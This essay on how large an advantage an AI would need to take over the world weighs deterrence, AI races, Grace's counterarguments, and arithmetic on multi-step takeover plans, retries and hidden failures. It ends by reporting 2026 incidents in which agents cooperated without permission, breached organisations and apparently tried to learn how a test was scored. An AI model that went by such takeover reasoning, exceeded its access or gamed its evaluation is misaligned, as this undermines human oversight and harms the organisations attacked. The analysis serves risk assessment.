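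Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage particularly hard to achieve. Deterrence works as long as a country's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, enough of their weapons would survive an attack, and the retaliation would hurt the attacker in a way that matters to it. pimpale argues that an advantage isn't decisive unless it removes at least one of these conditions. The last condition might not hold for an AI, even one that isn't especially intelligent, because a threat to destroy cities deters only an opponent that cares about them. But retaliation could still hurt an AI that depended on power stations and chip factories.

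### Rivals who stay close behind

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single advance would give its owner control of the world. They imagine AI progressing through numbered levels of capability. People who want their country to race for AGI seem to assume that reaching some level would let it dominate competitors just one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country might instead need to be many levels ahead, for example at level 30 when its competitors are at level 15.

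The head start a country needs to lead by fifteen levels depends on the pace of progress. It needs two and a half years if each level takes two months, but only fifteen weeks if AI takes over the research and each level takes a week. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, similarly argues that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive."

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect small leads. Advancing the frontier may be getting harder, while followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them. Experts generally rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only the top level would keep out the best-equipped states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who infer from the history of earlier technologies that a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly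 into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and robotics is advancing comparatively slowly.

A country that expected to lose might also sabotage the leader's project or attack its data centres. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a deterrence system called "mutually assured AI malfunction", based on this threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could delay progress but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary. It would work only if every important government believed the threat, and a mistaken attack could lead to nuclear war.

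They accept that none of these considerations is conclusive, since an intelligence explosion might turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone could react. They reply that a country in the middle of an explosion would be more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case the country wouldn't dominate anybody. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't count against premise 3, because the AI might keep the advantage that the country had lost.

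A state that steals its rival's best model normally catches up with the rival. But if the model is secretly hostile to humans, the state has only acquired another copy of the AI that threatens them both.

### People with AI of their own

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an AI should be compared with a whole society, rather than with one human, as many arguments about takeover do. About a hundred thousand people took several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann might contribute a lot to one such project, but it couldn't replace everyone working on it. An AI twice as smart as any person also wouldn't have technology twice as good as ours, because each person adds almost nothing to the total, and doubling that contribution would still add very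 little.

This is a strong objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman system could quickly take over, but it is much weaker against Karnofsky's 300 million copies, which could staff 3,000 projects of that size. Grace agrees that the total amount of thinking matters, and expects that AIs with slightly more ability in total than von Neumann couldn't take over the world, while AIs as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. Between those extremes, whether AIs could take over also depends on how much of their thinking goes into gaining power. If 300 million copies spent 99% of their time on the work people gave them, the remaining 1% would equal the work of 3 million people.

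The defenders would have AI too. Grace points out that an independent AI artist would be far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use AI art software. One of her readers replies that if AI is better than a human, two AIs are better than a human with an AI, and the human would be a "third wheel". Grace expects AIs that act by themselves to have an advantage mainly in fast-changing situations. Getting out a calculator is a nuisance when shopping for groceries, but hardly matters when making a large financial decision. People with good tools may likewise do nearly as well as an independent AI at slow, important work such as scientific research.

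Critics of Grace's essay argue that some level of AI capability must be enough to take over the world as it was in 2022. That may be true, but the world has changed since then. The capability needed for a takeover could rise as AI improves, because people may get better at controlling AI and may use trusted systems to watch the others. It could also fall if people connect AI to more of the systems they depend on.

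In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyze arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun predicts that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to persuade them, and that these assistants will block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. His forecast about assistants assumes they will be loyal, but in Karnofsky's scenario, even the AIs that people turn to for help may be working with the attackers.

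### Access and human labour

An AI's power also depends on what people let it do. Grace suggests that AIs may not be able to own property or vote, and that their earnings may go to their owners. People may also sometimes prefer a human or a less capable system to an AI whose goals they can't check. These limits would increase the advantage an AI needed. But an AI that already controls a company's bank accounts and software needs hardly any advantage to do a great deal of damage there. Grace adds that persuasive AIs might talk people into giving them more power, for example by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

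She also compares AI with corporations. Corporations can do things that no individual can, and their goals often conflict with other people's, but they haven't taken over the world. One likely reason is that they consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or go to the police. That safeguard would disappear in a company staffed by copies of one AI if the copies all had the same goals.

An AI's dependence on human labour would restrain it in a similar way. As long as people run the power stations, repair the servers and make the chips, an AI that killed them would cut off its own electricity and hardware. It might still rule them, as kings have ruled the farmers who fed them, but it would have to leave its workers healthy, skilled and able to communicate, which would help them resist. Capable robots would remove much of this protection and make it easier for an AI to meet the RAND team's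 condition of running without human maintainers.

### Ten steps at 95%

A plan with many steps often fails even if each step is likely to work. Suppose that a takeover needs ten steps and the AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

At 80% per step, the AI's chance of success would be only 11%, so a fairly small improvement in skill makes a large difference to a long plan. Defenders can benefit from the same arithmetic, since one additional safeguard that stops the AI half the time would reduce its chance from 60% to 30%.

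These figures allow only one attempt at each step. If the AI can try each step twice, its chance of succeeding at any one of them rises to

1 − 0.05² = 0.9975,

and its chance of completing the plan rises to about 98%. This works only if failures go unnoticed. If half of all failures alert people and end the plan, second attempts raise the chance from 60% to only about 77%.

An AI also gains from having alternative plans. With two entirely separate ten-step plans, at least one succeeds 84% of the time. If the plans share five steps, the chance falls to 73%, because a failure at any shared step ruins both. Defenders would therefore gain most by guarding whatever every plan requires, such as access to large amounts of computing power.

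Repeated attempts also favour an AI that needs to succeed only once. But later attempts might be easier to stop, because people would learn from the earlier ones.

LeCun expects that kind of learning, and describes a long contest of measures and countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says people can recover from mistakes in ordinary computer security but get no second chance with an existential risk. Koçak and colleagues find that the two agree about the current state of AI and regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Most of the podcast's disagreements about existential risk were also about forecasts and causes, and few were about values.

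Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. AIs that waited for such a chance would make few failed attempts that people could learn from.

### Persuasion and break-ins in 2026

AI already has an advantage over human experts in persuasion, one of the skills that would be useful in a takeover. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

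Persuading someone to donate money is much easier than persuading them to hand over control of something dangerous. A person who guards a weapon or a data centre has rules to follow and colleagues to consult, so the same advantage in persuasion might achieve much less. But an AI can talk to millions of people at once, and a small effect on each could decide a close election.

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have also broken into real organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.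 Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. So an AI can get into an organisation's systems without being superintelligent, and hundreds of agents can cooperate without permission. However, these agents weren't trying to take over the world, and breaking into a company is much easier than keeping control of it after its owners have noticed. The incidents are good evidence that an AI with a limited advantage can do harm, but little evidence of how large an advantage it would need to keep what it had taken.
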